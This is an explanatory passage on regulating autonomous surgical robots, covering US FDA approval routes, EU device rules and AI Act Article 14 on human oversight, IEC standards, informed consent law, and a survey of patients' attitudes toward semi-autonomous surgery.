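The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes simple hand instruments, and class II includes most surgical robots. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm. These normally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

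Most class II robots reach the market through an easier route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route. The FDA then creates a new device category, usually with its own testing and labelling requirements, and later devices can use the first one as their predicate. The prostate robot AquaBeam took the De Novo route in 2017. Most of the robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 used 510(k), but a growing number used De Novo.

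None of these classes or routes depends on a level of autonomy, but autonomy can matter indirectly, because a device can't use 510(k) if its technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness from its predicate's. Replacing a hand-held saw with one that the robot moves could raise such questions, such as what happens if the surgeon fails to react. But a manufacturer could also develop a series of robots, each slightly more autonomous than its predicate. Because the FDA would compare each robot with the one before, it might never compare the last with the first.

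Clearance is also a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. Coste, Barbot and Chevalier, in *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, examined ten marketed surgical robots that they judged to use AI. All those that had reached the American market did so through 510(k). Only six of the 30 studies they analysed took place at more than one centre, and very few tested the AI's own performance or safety. Seven of the ten manufacturers did not explicitly mention AI or machine learning. The reviewers had to infer its presence partly from sales material, so their selection may include robots in which AI does very little.

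#### Devices and the practice of medicine

The FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine. Under federal law, the agency's device rules don't limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. A surgeon can therefore use a cleared robot for an operation that the FDA never reviewed. In 2019, the agency warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of robotic devices for mastectomy, but it left the decision to surgeons and patients.

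State medical boards license surgeons, and hospitals decide which of them may use which machine. This division works while the machine is a tool. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a robot at level 5, and possibly level 4, would also be practising medicine, which is outside the FDA's role. The difficulty starts at levels 2 and 3, where safety depends on the robot and its supervisor together, but the FDA reviews the robot and the hospital reviews the supervisor. The FDA can require a manufacturer to test the robot with typical users and to offer training, but it can't check that the surgeon on duty remembers the training.

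Stricter review can also make it harder to sue a device's manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device's design or warnings were inadequate, if the manufacturer followed the federal requirements. Clearance through 510(k) generally gives no such protection. If the FDA put highly autonomous robots in class III, patients would get a better-tested machine but might lose most of their claims against its manufacturer, which would give them a stronger reason to sue the surgeon.

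### European device rules and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes by risk, from I (the lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. For most class I devices, the manufacturer itself declares that it has met the rules. For all other devices, an independent organisation called a notified body has to check that the rules have been met.

Coste and colleagues found that all four teleoperated robots in their study were in class IIb. The six that share an instrument with the surgeon ranged from class I to class IIb. This affects patients because manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices, so most surgical robots are exempt.

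One classification rule comes close to grading devices by autonomy. A powered treatment device belongs in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". The regulation's examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. A robot that diagnosed a bleed and treated it by itself would seem to meet this definition. It is less clear whether the rule covers a robot that recognises a duct and clips it, since recognising normal anatomy may not count as diagnosis.

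The regulation also requires manufacturers to first design out danger as far as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. For example, a manufacturer that could have made an instrument move more slowly shouldn't instead tell the surgeon to watch it closely.

#### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a second set of rules for high-risk AI systems. An AI system in a medical device is high-risk if it is the device itself or a safety component of it, and the device needs a check by a notified body. A class I robot would therefore generally fall outside these rules, whatever its software does.

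Article 14 sets out what human oversight requires:

| Clause | What it requires | What it would mean for a surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | The console must let the surgeon supervise as well as operate |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | The design must allow for a surgeon who glances away |
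| 3 | Oversight matches the risk, the level of autonomy and the context, through measures that the provider builds in or that the user carries out | A robot that cuts by itself needs more than one that moves a camera |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | The surgeon must know that the policy has never seen inflamed tissue |
| 4(b) | They remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Training covers automation bias |
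| 4(c) | They can interpret its output correctly | "The left tube" must not pass for "the cystic duct" |
| 4(d) | They can decide not to use it, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | The surgeon can refuse a plan and finish by hand |
| 4(e) | They can interrupt it with a stop button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state | The needle must not tear the bowel when the robot stops |
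| 5 | Two people verify certain biometric identifications | Nothing |

Unlike the FDA's classes, clause 3 explicitly requires oversight to match the system's autonomy. Clause 4(e) is better than just requiring a stop button, because the system must stop in a safe state. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these provisions come close to requiring meaningful human control.

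Article 14 doesn't specify how long a surgeon must have to notice, decide and act, so a robot could have every feature in the table and still move too fast to supervise. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a robot, but the word sets no minimum time for designers to meet. The requirements in clause 4 also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". That might allow a robot that acts without a veto in an emergency, though its manufacturer would have to explain why leaving out the override was proportionate.

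#### Which date applies to surgical robots

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Surgical robots therefore fall under the second date, a year later than the original date of 2 August 2027.

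Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the European Commission had proposed moving medical devices, including surgical robots, from this part of the Act to another, but the final text kept them under both sets of rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expressed the industry's disappointment, as the trade body had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through the device regulation alone. It also noted that industrial AI had won an exemption. Its complaint about duplicate paperwork is reasonable, but the device regulation has no equivalent of Article 14, so a simple exemption would have removed the clearest legal statement of what a supervising surgeon needs.

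Two details could narrow the rules further. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market, which come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, a narrower definition of "safety component" takes effect on the same day in August 2028. A manufacturer might argue that this definition no longer covers a program that only improves efficiency, but that argument would be hard to defend for software that decides where to cut.

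### What the technical standards cover

Laws set general requirements, and manufacturers usually rely on technical standards to show they have met them. Two documents from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the most relevant.

IEC 60601-4-1, the technical report that splits autonomy into four functions, gives manufacturers guidance on considering autonomy when managing risk. It sets no requirements that they could fail to meet.

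IEC 80601-2-77 sets safety requirements for "robotically assisted surgical equipment". As Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues summarise its definition, a robotic surgical instrument is an invasive device that such equipment manipulates to perform surgical tasks. The definition depends on what holds the instrument, not on who decides where it goes, so it covers both a teleoperated da Vinci and a robot that sews by itself. This is convenient for rules about electrical safety or unintended movement, but manufacturers can't use the definition to work out how much more supervision the second robot needs.

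The document about autonomy is therefore not binding, and the one that sets requirements doesn't grade them by autonomy. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found that surgical robots still had no universal standard for levels of autonomy. A useful standard would label the levels and also specify tests, such as how quickly a typical surgeon must be able to stop the robot and whether they can finish the operation afterwards.

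### What should a patient be told?

A patient can't consent to a risk that nobody has mentioned. Since the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), English law has required doctors to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Many patients would surely consider it significant that a machine will make the incision.

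The word "robotic" on a consent form doesn't specify how much the robot does on its own, since it also covers teleoperation. The surgeon should describe the robot's role step by step: who plans, who moves the instrument, and who checks the result.

The patient also needs to know what the surgeon can do if something goes wrong. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that consent for more autonomous robots should cover the surgeon's power to override them, which may be crucial early on, when nobody has reliable statistics. They add that explaining how the surgeon can stop the robot may reassure patients. That reassurance is justified only if the explanation is accurate. "I'll be watching and can stop it at any time" is misleading if the clip closes faster than anyone can react. A more honest version is: "I'll approve each clip before the robot places it. Once it starts to close, I can't stop it, but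 I can usually remove it afterwards."

Missing evidence is the hardest thing to explain. If a robot has done a step in 40 patients without a serious error, a surgeon could truthfully say that it has never failed, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. The patient should hear how many operations the robot has done, whether they involved people or animals, and that rare problems may not have appeared yet. This is close to what the German court required for ROBODOC.

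A patient deciding whether to have a robot operate on their bowel needs to know how their own surgeon has done with that robot and without it, as well as how the robot does on average. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that evidence of better precision, bleeding and recovery time could settle patients' worries about whether a robot is as good as conventional surgery, and they give STAR's results in pigs as an example. This is too optimistic, because even good human data would describe only the average. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues warn that doctors may be liable for negligence if they withhold information about the risks of using the robot or about their own skill with it.

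Ficuciello and colleagues would let a robotics engineer answer technical questions that the surgeon can't, which they think could preserve the patient's trust. An engineer can explain a failure rate better than a surgeon who is guessing. But an engineer who works for the manufacturer has an interest in the answer, and the patient should know that. A surgeon who can't explain the robot's main limits is also poorly placed to supervise it. Ficuciello and colleagues add that engineers may need to be in the operating room and must keep what they learn about the patient confidential.

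A patient who consents to robotic surgery accepts the risks that remain when everyone does their job, but does not excuse a negligent surgeon or a defective product.

### What patients say they want

The most detailed evidence comes from *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, for which researchers at Vanderbilt University interviewed 50 recent surgery patients between April and July 2025. Twenty-three knew that a robot had been involved in their surgery. In the interviews, 56% said they were quite or extremely willing to have an operation with a robot that could do some things without the surgeon's control.

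Willingness varied widely by task, which that figure doesn't show. 43% were highly willing when the robot would control the instruments (the abstract gives 46%), but only 14% were when it would control decisions that could leave them disabled. Nearly everyone wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control over everything, including the instruments.

The participants also chose what they would need to know before agreeing:

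| Information | Share who wanted it |
|---|---|
| How the surgical team will use the robot | 98% |
| The risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robotic surgery | 86% |
| Evidence that such robots work | 78% |
| How much autonomy the robot will have | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a system failure | 74% |
| Alternatives to using the robot | 74% |
| The limits of what the robot can do | 60% |
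| Payments from the surgeon or hospital to the manufacturer | 22% |

Several participants compared the robot to a trainee. Surgeons are expected to tell patients when a trainee will do part of an operation, and these patients wanted to be told when a machine would. The comparison is good because it concerns who is acting and how experienced they are, and patients can use it without understanding robotics.

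With 50 people, the true share behind the 56% could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%, so the study can't show that most patients would agree. The researchers contacted 572 people to find these 50, and those who took part may have been unusually interested in technology. The interviewers also described several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery at the start, which probably raised willingness, and none of the participants were deciding about a real operation.

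Larger surveys asked about existing robots. The Vanderbilt researchers cite a survey of 727 members of the public, in which 72% believed robotic surgery gave better outcomes but 55% still preferred conventional surgery. In another, of 440 potential knee-replacement patients, the main concerns were harm from a malfunction, a smaller role for the surgeon and a lack of supporting research. In a third, 383 people who had already had surgery were more likely than surgeons to consider every type of information about the robot essential, which suggests that surgeons left to their own judgement would tell patients too little. Jain and Fosch-Villaronga (2022) report that official surveys across the EU between 2015 and 2019 found people uncomfortable with the idea of a robot operating on them.

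Many of the Vanderbilt patients who would let a robot hold the instruments would not let it make a decision that could leave them disabled. That distinction mattered most to the patients, and a consent form with a single box for "robotic surgery" would miss it. Hospitals could ask about the two separately, and the surgeon could then set the robot to wait for approval wherever the patient wants a person to decide.
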